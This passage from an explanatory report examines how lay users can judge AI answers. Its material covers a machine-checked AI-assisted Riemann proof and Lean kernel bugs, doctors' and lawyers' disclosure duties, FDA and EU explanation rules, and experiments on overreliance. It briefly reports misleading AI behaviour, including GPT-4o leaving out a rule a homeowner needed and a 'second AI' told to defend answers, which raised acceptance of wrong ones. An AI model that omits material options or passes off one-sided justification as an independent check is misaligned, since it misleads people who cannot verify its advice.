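The Riemann proof had an advantage here because Loeffler and Stoll had published a formal statement of the hypothesis 16 months earlier, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). The statement is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts in number theory had vetted it. The Lean and Mathlib communities put it in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

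A layperson also has to trust the kernel, which can contain mistakes like any other program. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), traces this to a missing check in the kernel. The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, because of an unrelated bug that its developers had since fixed.

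*Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on Machine Logic by the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson, questions whether second checkers are worth having. Paulson knew of no case where one had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI specialising in cybersecurity had helped find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Those bugs came from a deliberate search and had not led anyone to believe a false theorem, but they are still a good reason to run a second checker.

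Lean's developers have since added stronger checkers. One, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof, provided that the set theory behind it is consistent. De Moura (2026) acknowledges in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that con-leche could still go wrong if the software used to build and run it has bugs. Another checker, con-ron, is a translation of con-leche into a different programming language, so the same bug is unlikely to affect both. Lean's kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers all accepted the Riemann proof.

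Finally, a layperson relies on the people who ran the checks. Dozens reported that the code compiled, meaning Lean processed all of it without errors. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports separate tests at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, so no extra assumption had been added. Lean's kernel accepted every file, and nanoda found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems depend. Sutherland (2026), at MIT, had reported similar results on the day of the release in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

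On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, also written with Claude. Rubinstein's team checked this version too, and six kernels accepted it.

Claude was involved in more of this work than one might like. It helped find the proof, Rubinstein and Sutherland both used Anthropic's Claude Code to run their checks, and Claude wrote con-leche under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, who describes the work in *Riemann con leche* (2026). But the results came from the checking programs, including nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote. Rubinstein has also published the scripts, so anyone with a powerful enough computer can repeat the tests, though most people don't have one. Xena describes having to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to compile a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

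### Why passing the check is good evidence

A subtly wrong proof can persuade a reader as a correct one can, but a proof checker will almost always reject it. Suppose that only 1% of claimed proofs of famous conjectures are correct, and that a checker passes every correct proof and one in 10,000 wrong ones. Of a million claimed proofs, 10,000 correct ones and 99 wrong ones would pass, so a proof that passes has about a 99% chance of being correct.

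Now suppose people judge the same proofs by how convincing they sound, and find 95% of the right ones and 85% of the wrong ones convincing. A convincing proof would then have about a 1% chance of being right. Nobody knows what share of wrong proofs Lean accepts, but it would have to be very high for Lean's check to be as weak as this.

Landymore reports that another mathematician released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis at around the same time. People wrote that proof, and it is under 1,000 pages long, so experts may be able to read it and find out whether it works. Until they do, a layperson has much better reason to believe the unreadable proof, because a computer can check it.

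The check covers only the formal proof, not any explanation published beside it. Rubinstein has posted a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof, written with three AI systems. The unfinished draft reduces the hypothesis to 13 further claims and proves none of them outright. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that an AI can change the meaning of a written argument while translating it into Lean, so a flawed argument can accompany a valid formal proof. They found that OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to its Lean version. This doesn't undermine the Lean proof, but a lay user who sees "verified" next to an answer will probably assume it covers the explanation as well.

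### What a program can check in medicine and law

A computer can check some parts of a medical or legal answer much as it checks a line of Lean. Rao and colleagues' program, for example, tested whether web pages existed. A similar program could look up the names of court cases.

A program can also compare a dose with a limit. The usual maximum dose of paracetamol for an adult is 4 grams in 24 hours. If an assistant recommended two 500-milligram tablets every four hours, the total would be 6 grams in 24 hours, and the program could block the answer. A program can also count the days to a filing deadline from the starting date and the time allowed.

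These checks are worth having because they don't depend on the user's knowledge or patience, but they miss a lot. In the Arizona appeal over a mother's will, a program that looked up every case name would have caught only two of the six defective citations. The dose checker would pass advice to take eight tablets a day if the user was also taking a cold remedy containing paracetamol but hadn't mentioned it.

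Checking whether a source supports a claim requires judgement. SourceCheckup, the system for auditing medical citations, leaves that judgement to a language model, which makes it useful for finding likely errors in bulk. But the model is judging another AI's work, and the two may misread a source in the same way.

The homeowner who wanted a metal fence had a legal problem similar to the misstated theorem. A program could check the fence against a height limit only if someone had first chosen the right rule and supplied the fence's height and location, and neither GPT-4o nor the homeowner had done so. Experts settled the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before any proof, whereas lay users have to state their own problem.

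Even with a complete description, no fixed set of rules can settle most diagnoses. Several conditions can produce the same symptoms, so a diagnosis can follow sensibly from everything the patient said and still be wrong. A prognosis is usually a probability, so if an assistant gives someone an 80% chance of recovery and they don't recover, that alone doesn't show the assistant was wrong. In law, two judges can agree on the facts and on what earlier courts decided, yet disagree about which precedent is closer to the case. A program could apply one judge's method consistently, but that would not prove the other judge wrong.

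Medicine does have other tests that an answer can fail. If the woman with the skipped heartbeats wears a portable heart monitor while they are happening, the recording should show whether they are the extra beats the assistant described. She doesn't have to read the recording herself, as long as someone competent does. The hardest test of a legal claim is scrutiny by an opponent's lawyer or a judge, which often comes after the user has acted on the advice.

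### Correct answers without understanding

Many mathematicians are unhappy with proofs like Alpöge's even when they accept the results as correct. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The medallists accept that AI can solve major open problems, but describe solving them as a means to understanding and a rough measure of it. A famous problem is valuable partly because people usually have to find new ideas to solve it. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Riemann hypothesis: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

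De Toffoli and Duede add that mathematicians don't have to take anyone's word for a theorem with a traditional proof, since in principle they can go through the proof themselves. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that ideas of proof and understanding have always changed. Some proofs by human mathematicians already run to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to work out what the AI proofs mean, as they have with these long human proofs.

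A proof that no one can read changes little for a layperson who only wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. They could not have followed a 100-page proof written for mathematicians either, and would have had to take an expert's word for it.

Someone with a medical or legal problem loses more when an answer comes without reasons, because the reasons can show which facts about the person the answer depends on. If a system told the woman with the skipped heartbeats only that they were harmless, she would have no hint that a recent faint mattered, even if the system had an excellent record.

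Lay users also depend indirectly on experts' understanding. Lean could determine whether Alpöge's code proved the formal statement, but people who understood number theory had to confirm that the statement was the Riemann hypothesis. Similarly, when a program checks a dose or a deadline, an expert has to decide which limit or rule it should apply.

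## What doctors, lawyers and software makers must explain by law

Long before AI assistants existed, doctors and lawyers had to explain their work to people who could not check it. Doctors in the UK and lawyers in the United States must explain enough for people to make their own choices. In the European Union, companies must explain automated decisions so that people can contest them. In the United States, makers of medical software can avoid regulation if they meet certain conditions, which include explaining the software's recommendations and designing it for health professionals. Lay people always depend on something besides the explanation, such as a licence, a regulator or a court. None of these duties clearly applies when someone asks a general-purpose AI assistant a medical or legal question.

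### The risk Nadine Montgomery never heard about

In 1999 Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes and was just over five feet tall, was expecting her first baby. Women with diabetes tend to have large babies with broad shoulders, and there was a 9–10% risk that the shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, did not tell her this. Montgomery later sued on her son's behalf, and in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) the UK Supreme Court changed what doctors have to explain.

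McLellan told the trial court that she spent little or no time discussing this risk with patients because serious harm to the baby was so unlikely. When the shoulders get stuck, the chance of nerve damage in the arm is about 0.2%, and the chance of cerebral palsy or death from lack of oxygen is below 0.1%. She also thought most women who heard about the risk would ask for a caesarean section, which she believed was not in their interests.

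The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and McLellan needed 12 minutes to free him. He was short of oxygen during that time and has cerebral palsy. Nerve damage also paralysed one of his arms. A planned caesarean would have prevented both injuries.

Montgomery was better able than most patients to question a doctor. She had a degree in molecular biology and worked for a drug company, and her mother and sister were GPs. She had told McLellan more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. But she had not asked about specific risks, and the Scottish courts held that McLellan did not have to describe them in response to a general worry.

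Those courts also applied the professional practice test, under which doctors are not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what they did. Some expert witnesses thought it reasonable not to mention the risk, so Montgomery lost.

The seven Supreme Court judges unanimously reversed that result. They held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The judges cited an Australian case in which a patient who was already blind in one eye faced a small risk of going blind in the other. That risk mattered far more to her than it would to most people.

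The judges declined to set a percentage above which a risk counts, because its importance also depends on how it would affect the patient's life and what the alternatives are. They also rejected the idea that patients must ask the right question, since the patients who know least are the least able to ask it. Lay users of AI have the same difficulty, as the narrow questions in Bean and colleagues' trial showed.

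The patient must also be able to understand the explanation. Doctors do not meet their duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or by routinely asking for a signature on a consent form. They may recommend a treatment, but they must explain why they prefer it and make sure the patient knows the pros and cons of each option. This resembles the two-sided explanations in the exam experiment, but with a clear recommendation added.

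The UK Supreme Court considered several objections. Some patients would rather trust their doctor than hear every risk, and the judges replied that these patients can decline the information. Appointments are short, but the judges thought a legal duty would make hurried doctors stop and talk. The duty might lead to more lawsuits, though patients who knew the risks and chose for themselves might be less inclined to sue. The judges accepted that the new test would make case outcomes harder to predict. Doctors can still withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health, but not to prevent a choice the doctor disagrees with.

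Montgomery also had to prove that being told about the risk would have prevented the injuries. The best evidence came from McLellan, who had testified that she didn't mention the risk because any diabetic patient told about it would have asked for a caesarean.

### What the doctor still decides

The explanation would have let Montgomery weigh a 9–10% risk against an operation, but she could not have checked the figure. The judges left such matters to professional skill. Doctors' training and licensing, and the possibility of suing for negligence, protect patients from mistakes in medical judgement.

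A later case, *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), shows how much discretion this leaves the doctor. A man went into hospital twice with chest pains and saw the same cardiologist both times. She did not discuss anti-inflammatory drugs with him because she did not think they were appropriate. He later died, and his family argued that she should have told him about the drugs as an alternative.

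The Supreme Court ruled against the family. It held that the professional practice test determines which alternative treatments are reasonable, and that doctors need not mention the others. In the judges' example, a condition has ten possible treatments. If a doctor judges that only four are reasonable, and a responsible body of medical opinion agrees, the doctor must explain those four but can leave out the other six.

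Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023), a summary by a group of barristers, stresses that doctors still must not mention only the treatment they prefer. But a patient who hears about four treatments cannot tell whether the doctor should have mentioned a fifth. Other doctors' standards protect the patient here, and a court can reject even a common medical opinion if it does not stand up to logical analysis.

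An AI assistant also chooses which options to mention. When GPT-4o advised the homeowner to accept the council's demand for a timber fence, it left out the rule that might have allowed the metal one. If a solicitor had left it out, a court could have asked whether a competent solicitor would have done the same. The standard a court would apply to GPT-4o is much less clear.

### What a lawyer must explain

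The American Bar Association writes model rules of conduct for lawyers, which US states can adopt or change. Under Model Rule 1.4(b), lawyers must tell clients enough about a case for them to make informed decisions. Nebraska's rule for lawyers uses the same words. Nebraska lawyers must also consult clients about how to pursue the clients' aims, keep them informed and answer reasonable requests for information.

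Suppose a client is claiming $60,000 and the other side offers $20,000 to settle. The lawyer puts the chance of winning at 40% and the cost of a trial at $10,000, which the client would have to pay either way. On average, going to trial would bring in:

0.4 × $60,000 − $10,000 = $14,000

The offer is better on average, but the client's choice may also depend on whether they want a public judgment or could not afford to lose. The explanation lets them make that choice, but it doesn't let them check the 40% estimate. If a good lawyer would have said 70%, going to trial would be worth $32,000 on average, and the client could settle for too little without noticing.

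Other duties cover what the client can't check. Model Rule 1.1 requires lawyers to be competent, with the knowledge and thorough preparation the case needs. Model Rule 1.7 limits when they can act despite a conflict of interest. Hinshaw's *Lawyers' Lawyer Newsletter* (2021), from a US law firm, quotes an official comment that ties the information lawyers give clients to "the duty to act in the client's best interests". A lawyer who breaks these rules can face professional discipline, and a client harmed by careless advice may be able to sue for malpractice.

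These duties give clients the kind of reasons Hardwig described, which concern the expert rather than the claim. They also relate to two of Goldman's five kinds of evidence, credentials and interests. Loyalty matters because a lawyer's interests can differ from the client's. For example, a lawyer who charges by the hour earns more from a trial than from a quick settlement, and the client would struggle to tell whether this influenced the lawyer's reasons for refusing an offer.

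A good explanation may also make the client less confident, like the lawyer's frank warning to the tenant with the dog in Schneiders and colleagues' study. A lawyer seeking a high rating from the participants might have left that warning out.

### Medical software that a professional can review

US law treats reasons given to professionals differently from reasons given to patients. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, but in 2016 Congress exempted certain programs that support medical decisions. The FDA published its latest guidance on the exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a version containing a minor correction on 29 January. To be exempt, software must meet all four conditions in the table. Some of the examples on the right fail more than one.

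| Condition | Example that fails it |
|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces | A program that detects irregular rhythms from a heart trace |
| It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines | A program that checks readings from a continuous glucose monitor every 30 minutes |
| It supports a health professional's decisions | A program that calculates insulin doses for a diabetic patient to use |
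| It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they need not mainly rely on them | A program that ranks depression treatments but does not provide the full studies behind the ranking |

Under the fourth condition, an explanation is a reason to regulate software less. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language which information the software uses, how they built and tested it, and which patients the test data came from. With each recommendation it makes, the software should also show the professional the relevant facts about the patient and note anything missing from the record.

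One of the FDA's examples, a program that suggests treatments for advanced kidney disease, qualifies because it names the guidelines it follows, shows how the patient's details match them, and flags missing information. A program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram doesn't qualify. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases, but they don't reveal which variables most influenced a recommendation, or give enough detail about the test data for a doctor to judge whether the results apply to a particular patient.

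This requires far more than a paragraph arguing that the answer is right. A doctor can look up the guideline, compare it with the patient's notes and disagree. The texts in the mole study did not include results from testing the classifier on moles like the one in the photograph.

The FDA recognises that professionals also need time to review a recommendation. Software for urgent decisions, such as a sepsis alarm, fails the fourth condition. The FDA reasons that people in a hurry are more prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the US law firm Covington, points out that the FDA has still not defined which decisions are "time critical".

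Professionals with plenty of time can also rely on AI too much. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, more doctors deferred to the AI when they saw its answer and a written explanation before forming their own view. This suggests that professionals who are able to review a recommendation may not do so. It doesn't show that the exemption fails, because the explanations contained much less than the FDA recommends.

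### Why software for patients falls outside the exemption

The exemption covers only software for health professionals, whom the FDA defines as people with a licence, registration or certificate to provide health care. This includes licensed clinical social workers. Software that gives medical recommendations to patients or their carers meets the legal definition of a device, however well it explains the recommendations.

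Congress wrote this limit into the law, and the FDA's guidance doesn't justify it at length. But the limit fits the idea behind the fourth condition, that a recommendation is safer if its reader can find the mistakes. Most patients could read about the kidney program's guidelines but could not judge whether the program had applied them properly.

The FDA may not have tested a program that counts as a medical device, and it won't necessarily stop people from using it. Under other policies, the agency chooses not to enforce its requirements for some lower-risk software. It says it supports wider patient access to safe and effective tools and will add examples to those policies as the tools develop.

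The guidance classifies software for patients as a device and mentions AI among the methods that developers should describe, so Covington slightly overstates its case in calling the guidance silent on consumer tools and AI. But the guidance doesn't explain how a company could make an AI's recommendations safe for someone who cannot review them, which is what the maker of a health assistant would most want to know.

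### An explanation that did not match the decision

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how the credit-rating company had reached that result, it gave her a score and told her it had weighted certain facts about her equally.

According to the Austrian court that later heard her case, this score showed that CK's credit was very good. If so, the company's explanation was unfaithful, because it did not describe the assessment that led to the refusal. CK had already won a ruling in 2019 that the company had not told her enough. But Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had met its duty, even though the company had given her no further information.

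The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that this right requires the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, so a plausible account of some other calculation is not enough.

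The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result.

Suppose a company requires 60 points and gives someone 55, made up of 30 for past payments, 15 for income and 10 for two years at the same address. The company could tell them that four years at that address would have earned another 10 points and changed the result. If they had actually lived there for six years, they could correct the mistake without understanding statistics or judging whether the scoring system was fair.

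The right exists partly to help people correct mistakes like this. The GDPR lets people give their view of a fully automated decision, contest it and ask for a person to intervene. The Court of Justice of the EU reasoned that people could not fully use these rights without first understanding why the company made its decision.

### Who checks that the explanation is true

An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted CK to receive much more, including the mathematical formula, the value for each factor, and the ranges within which different facts earned the same value. The expert also wanted her to receive a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same method in the six months before and after hers, so that she could test whether its account was accurate.

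She has a right to check that her personal data are correct, and the company must explain why the real assessment differed from the score it had given her. The Court of Justice did not require the company to give her the means to test the whole explanation. If the company objects that some of the information is a trade secret or concerns other people, it must give that information to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. The judges also ruled that Austria could not have a general rule refusing access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

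This arrangement suits people who cannot check an explanation, because someone with the legal power to see the real calculation can compare the explanation with it. Data protection authorities can also demand the information they need for their own investigations. But somebody has to complain first, and most people would give up long before CK did. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years after she had won in Austria, and the phone contract would have cost €600 over five years.

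### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act adds a separate right in *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024). People can ask an organisation to explain a decision it made about them using the output of certain high-risk AI systems, in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services. They can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

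The GDPR right in CK's case applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 also covers decisions in which a person uses an AI's output, such as when a manager rejects a job applicant after reading an AI's assessment. But it requires less detail about the calculation, and the explanation must come from the organisation that used the AI, which may know little about how the system works.

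Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, the EU published the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that postponed much of the AI Act, partly because technical standards were late. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that, for systems in these areas, the rules for classifying high-risk systems and the duties of the companies that make and use them now apply from 2 December 2027. The Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas gives the same date in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

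Neither lists Article 86 among the postponed provisions, and the provisions they do list are in a different chapter. On that reading, the right has applied since August 2026. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027. An organisation could argue that nobody can use the right until then, so its practical starting date is uncertain.

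### How the rules compare

The table compares the five duties. The last column gives the main protection for a recipient who cannot judge whether an explanation, or a recommendation based on one, is right.

| Rule | Who explains | Purpose | Other protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed consent (UK) | Doctor | Choosing a treatment | Professional standards, negligence claims |
| Model Rule 1.4(b) (US) | Lawyer | Making decisions about one's case | Duties of competence and loyalty, discipline, malpractice claims |
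| Exemption for medical software (US) | Software maker | Letting a professional review a recommendation | The professional's judgement |
| GDPR (EU) | Company responsible for the automated decision | Contesting the decision | An authority or court that can see the calculation |
| Article 86 of the AI Act (EU) | Organisation that used the AI | Understanding the AI's part in the decision | The Act's other duties for high-risk systems, mostly from December 2027 |

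Patients and clients get explanations because some of what matters to the decision is for them to judge. Montgomery knew better than her doctor how she felt about an operation, and CK could recognise a mistake about her own circumstances. Both could use an explanation without checking the expert's work. Only the US software exemption relies on the reader to catch technical mistakes, and it requires the reader to be a professional.

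These rules mostly govern what an explanation contains and how clear it is. They do not require evidence that it improves anyone's judgement. The FDA comes closest to requiring such evidence, saying that some developers may need to test whether professionals can review the software's recommendations in practice. Clarity alone would be a poor standard for AI assistants, because the short, plain texts in the mole study still made people more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis.

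Faithfulness also matters more in some settings than in others. CK needed to know how the company had assessed her because she was contesting that assessment. A patient choosing a treatment mainly needs to know its risks and benefits, and how the doctor first thought of it matters less. But the patient would have good reason to want to know about a bonus the hospital paid the doctor for avoiding caesareans.

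### Which rules reach a general-purpose assistant

Suppose the woman with the skipped heartbeats asks a general-purpose assistant what is wrong, and it tells her not to worry. The duty in *Montgomery* falls on doctors, though the judges said their reasoning was also relevant to other healthcare providers. They were not considering software that anyone can use without becoming a patient. If a doctor used the assistant to prepare advice for her, the doctor would still have to explain the risks and alternatives.

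The same goes for legal advice. A lawyer who uses AI must still be competent and, under Rule 1.4, explain the case to the client, but that rule does not bind the company that made the AI. The man who lost his appeal over his mother's will had used AI research tools and had no lawyer whose duties could protect him.

The FDA's rules could reach further, because they apply to products rather than to members of a profession. Whether software is a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for. The FDA gives the example of activity monitors, which can measure a person's body but are not medical devices unless their makers specifically intend or market them for a medical purpose. The maker of a general-purpose assistant could make a similar argument, though this would probably be harder if the company promotes the product as a way to find out what symptoms mean.

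If the assistant counted as a device, it would not be exempt when advising her, because she is not a health professional. It would also lose the exemption if it analysed a recording from her heart monitor. The FDA might still decide not to enforce its requirements, depending on the risk. So the product would not be exempt even if it explained its advice well, and the lack of a good explanation would not by itself show that it broke the rules.

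If the GDPR covers the company's use of the personal data the woman typed into the assistant, it gives her rights over that data. But the right CK relied on concerns decisions made about a person, and here the woman decides for herself whether to see a doctor. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a score can itself be a decision if another company relies on it heavily. That ruling might help her if a health insurer refused her claim because of an AI's score, but it would be hard to apply to advice she asked for.

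Article 86 similarly applies only when an organisation has used a high-risk system to make a decision about someone, so it does not apply when a person uses an assistant for private purposes. It might apply to an employer that used the same assistant to choose between job applicants.

Article 50 of the AI Act, which has mostly applied since August 2026, does cover ordinary chatbots. It requires companies to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. That may stop someone from mistaking an assistant for a doctor, but it doesn't give them a right to the reasons for its advice or to any sign that the advice might be wrong.

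### Laws and lawsuits about chatbot advice

Some US states have passed laws specifically on AI that gives health advice. California's AB 489, which took effect in January 2026, forbids AI systems and their advertising from suggesting that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, though licensed therapists can still use it for tasks such as administration.

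California's law deals with false claims to credentials, which lay people use to decide whom to trust. An assistant could break it by introducing itself as a cardiologist, but not by giving mistaken advice about heartbeats without claiming a licence. The law applies only to health care, so it would not cover the answers in Schneiders and colleagues' study that began with phrases such as "As a lawyer".

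US states also restrict who may practise law, but it is less clear how those restrictions apply to chatbots. A strict reading could prevent chatbots from giving legal help to people who cannot afford a lawyer. A loose reading would let a company advise someone on their particular case without a lawyer's duties of competence and loyalty.

The insurer's lawsuit against OpenAI, over the woman who reopened a settled disability claim, concerns harm to the insurer rather than to her. The insurer was her opponent in that dispute and has an interest in recovering what it cost. Even if the insurer wins, the court may not have to decide what OpenAI owed the woman who took the advice.

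## When explanations help and which signals work

When someone asks a general-purpose assistant about a symptom or an eviction notice, usually no licensing board or court backs the answer. They have to judge the answer by what accompanies it, such as reasons, links, a statement of doubt, an opposing argument or a check by someone else. Only some of these signals lead people to accept fewer wrong answers, and much of the difference depends on how easy they make the answer to check.

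### Five signals compared

The table shows how much each signal changed acceptance rates, in percentage points, and which of Goldman's five kinds of evidence the signal most resembles.

| Signal | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Closest kind of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided explanation | +5 to +14 | +4 to +7 | Arguments | Wrong answers come with convincing reasons too |
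| Source link | +2 to +6 | −10 to −6 | Agreement from other experts | Most people don't open it |
| Stated uncertainty: first-person hedge | +2 | −15 | Track record, if calibrated | Helps little if people can't check |
| Stated uncertainty: one score | −6 | +3 | Track record, if calibrated | The AI's scores are often unreliable |
| Two-sided explanation | +7 | −7 | Arguments, including an opponent's | Can make a settled question look open |
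| Independent check: second AI's explanation | +7 | +33 | Third-party appraisal | The second AI may just defend the answer |
| Independent check: proof checker | Not tested | Not tested | Third-party appraisal | Covers only claims that someone can state formally |

The range for one-sided explanations comes from the mole, quiz and exam experiments. In the quiz, links had a larger effect on answers without an explanation than on answers with one. The data on hedges come from the experiment on medical questions, and the single score comes from Villavicencio and colleagues. The data on two-sided explanations come from the exam experiment, for which the table uses the acceptance rates that Palod and colleagues report directly.

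The rows give only a rough ranking of the signals, because the experiments used different questions and AIs. The figures for two-sided explanations and the single score could easily be due to chance. The hedges produced the largest fall in overreliance, probably because they prompted people to search.

An explanation gives the user only arguments. A two-sided explanation adds an opposing side, which in Goldman's account helps a novice judge a debate. A link can show that another expert agrees, although the assistant chooses which expert to cite. Stated confidence can substitute for a track record, but only if someone has tested its calibration. None of these signals covers interests and bias, so a user would have to find out about those elsewhere.

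### A second opinion that is not independent

The worst result in the table comes from an explanation falsely presented as an independent check. Irons and colleagues had 162 people review answers that an AI had extracted from news articles about conservation, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the full article, and another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer. The third group saw an explanation, which the researchers introduced as the work of "a different AI" that would check the answer. The researchers had told that AI to justify the answer, though its explanations sometimes included objections.

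Irons and colleagues report how many answers each group accepted and how many it judged correctly. With 30% of the answers wrong, those figures also give the share of wrong answers accepted:

acceptance of wrong answers = (acceptance of all answers − accuracy + 0.3) ÷ 0.6

For the group with explanations, this is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or 59.5%.

| What people had | Seconds per correct judgement | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
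|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 90.9% | 26.3% | 64.6 |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 84.1% | 19.3% | 64.8 |
| Explanation | 25.4 | 98.1% | 59.5% | 38.6 |

People who saw the explanation accepted wrong answers more than twice as often as people who saw the full article. They also trusted the AI behind the answers more (5.4 against 4.1 on a seven-point scale), but they trusted the explanation itself no more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs.

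Even an honest second AI may be swayed by reading the first one's explanation. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 AI models judged answers with and without a plausible explanation. Adding the explanation lowered the share of right answers they rejected by about 11 percentage points, and the share of wrong answers they rejected by a similar amount. Text that looked like an explanation but had no relevant content made them slightly more likely to reject an answer, so the content seems to have mattered.

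*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) also used AI models as judges, in this case of energy forecasts. Explanations made the judges more confident but no more accurate, and text without useful content raised their confidence too. The two papers have conflicting results on whether empty text persuades, and neither study included human participants. But both are reasons to have a second AI answer the question without seeing the first AI's explanation.

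*Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds that combining independent judgements by people and an AI improves accuracy, which supports keeping those judgements separate. A lay user's guess at a diagnosis may add little, so the independent judgement would usually have to come from another source.

### The cost of checking

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Here, "helps" means that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

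Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person can either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the route, they can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall, which takes far less work than finding a route. The Riemann proof is an extreme case of this, since it was very hard to find but a computer could check it.

Most explanations don't let people check an AI's answer without doing the task themselves. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that wrongly calls a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The reviewer did praise them, but ends by calling the film terrible. To find the mistake, a person has to read the whole review, which the AI was supposed to save them from doing. By contrast, if an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence saying so in a trusted biography, the reader only has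 to read that sentence to check the answer.

Fok and Weld reviewed 29 decision tasks from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in five, and in all five the person and AI together beat either alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's recommendation and confidence score worked without the explanation. The pattern is striking, but the results were already known when Fok and Weld classified the tasks, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

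Another of Fok and Weld's mazes has three exits, and the question is which one is closest. A route to one exit proves that a person can reach it, but not that the other exits are further away. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest route to each exit. The heartbeat reply has the same gap. It describes how extra beats would produce the thump the woman felt, but she would also need to know how well the other possible causes fit.

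*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested how much effort matters in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to pick out a maze's true exit from four options, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

Highlighting the route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Written directions ("left, up, right...") did not reduce it in any maze size. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) explains that checking the directions was as complex as solving the maze. In a small exploratory study, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

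People also accepted fewer wrong answers when solving a maze correctly earned them 50 cents rather than one. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

Vasconcelos told Stanford HAI that designers should make an AI's errors easy to spot when the task is hard. That is difficult in medicine and law. The blue line could expose the error only because the program had the locations of the walls. If a medical AI could detect its own mistakes that reliably, it could usually correct them before the user saw the answer.

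*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) reports a different result for hard questions in an experiment with 200 people. Participants read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options, including physician and surgeon. An AI suggested an answer, and for about half the participants it also highlighted the words that had influenced it most. The researchers measured a biography's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it without AI help.

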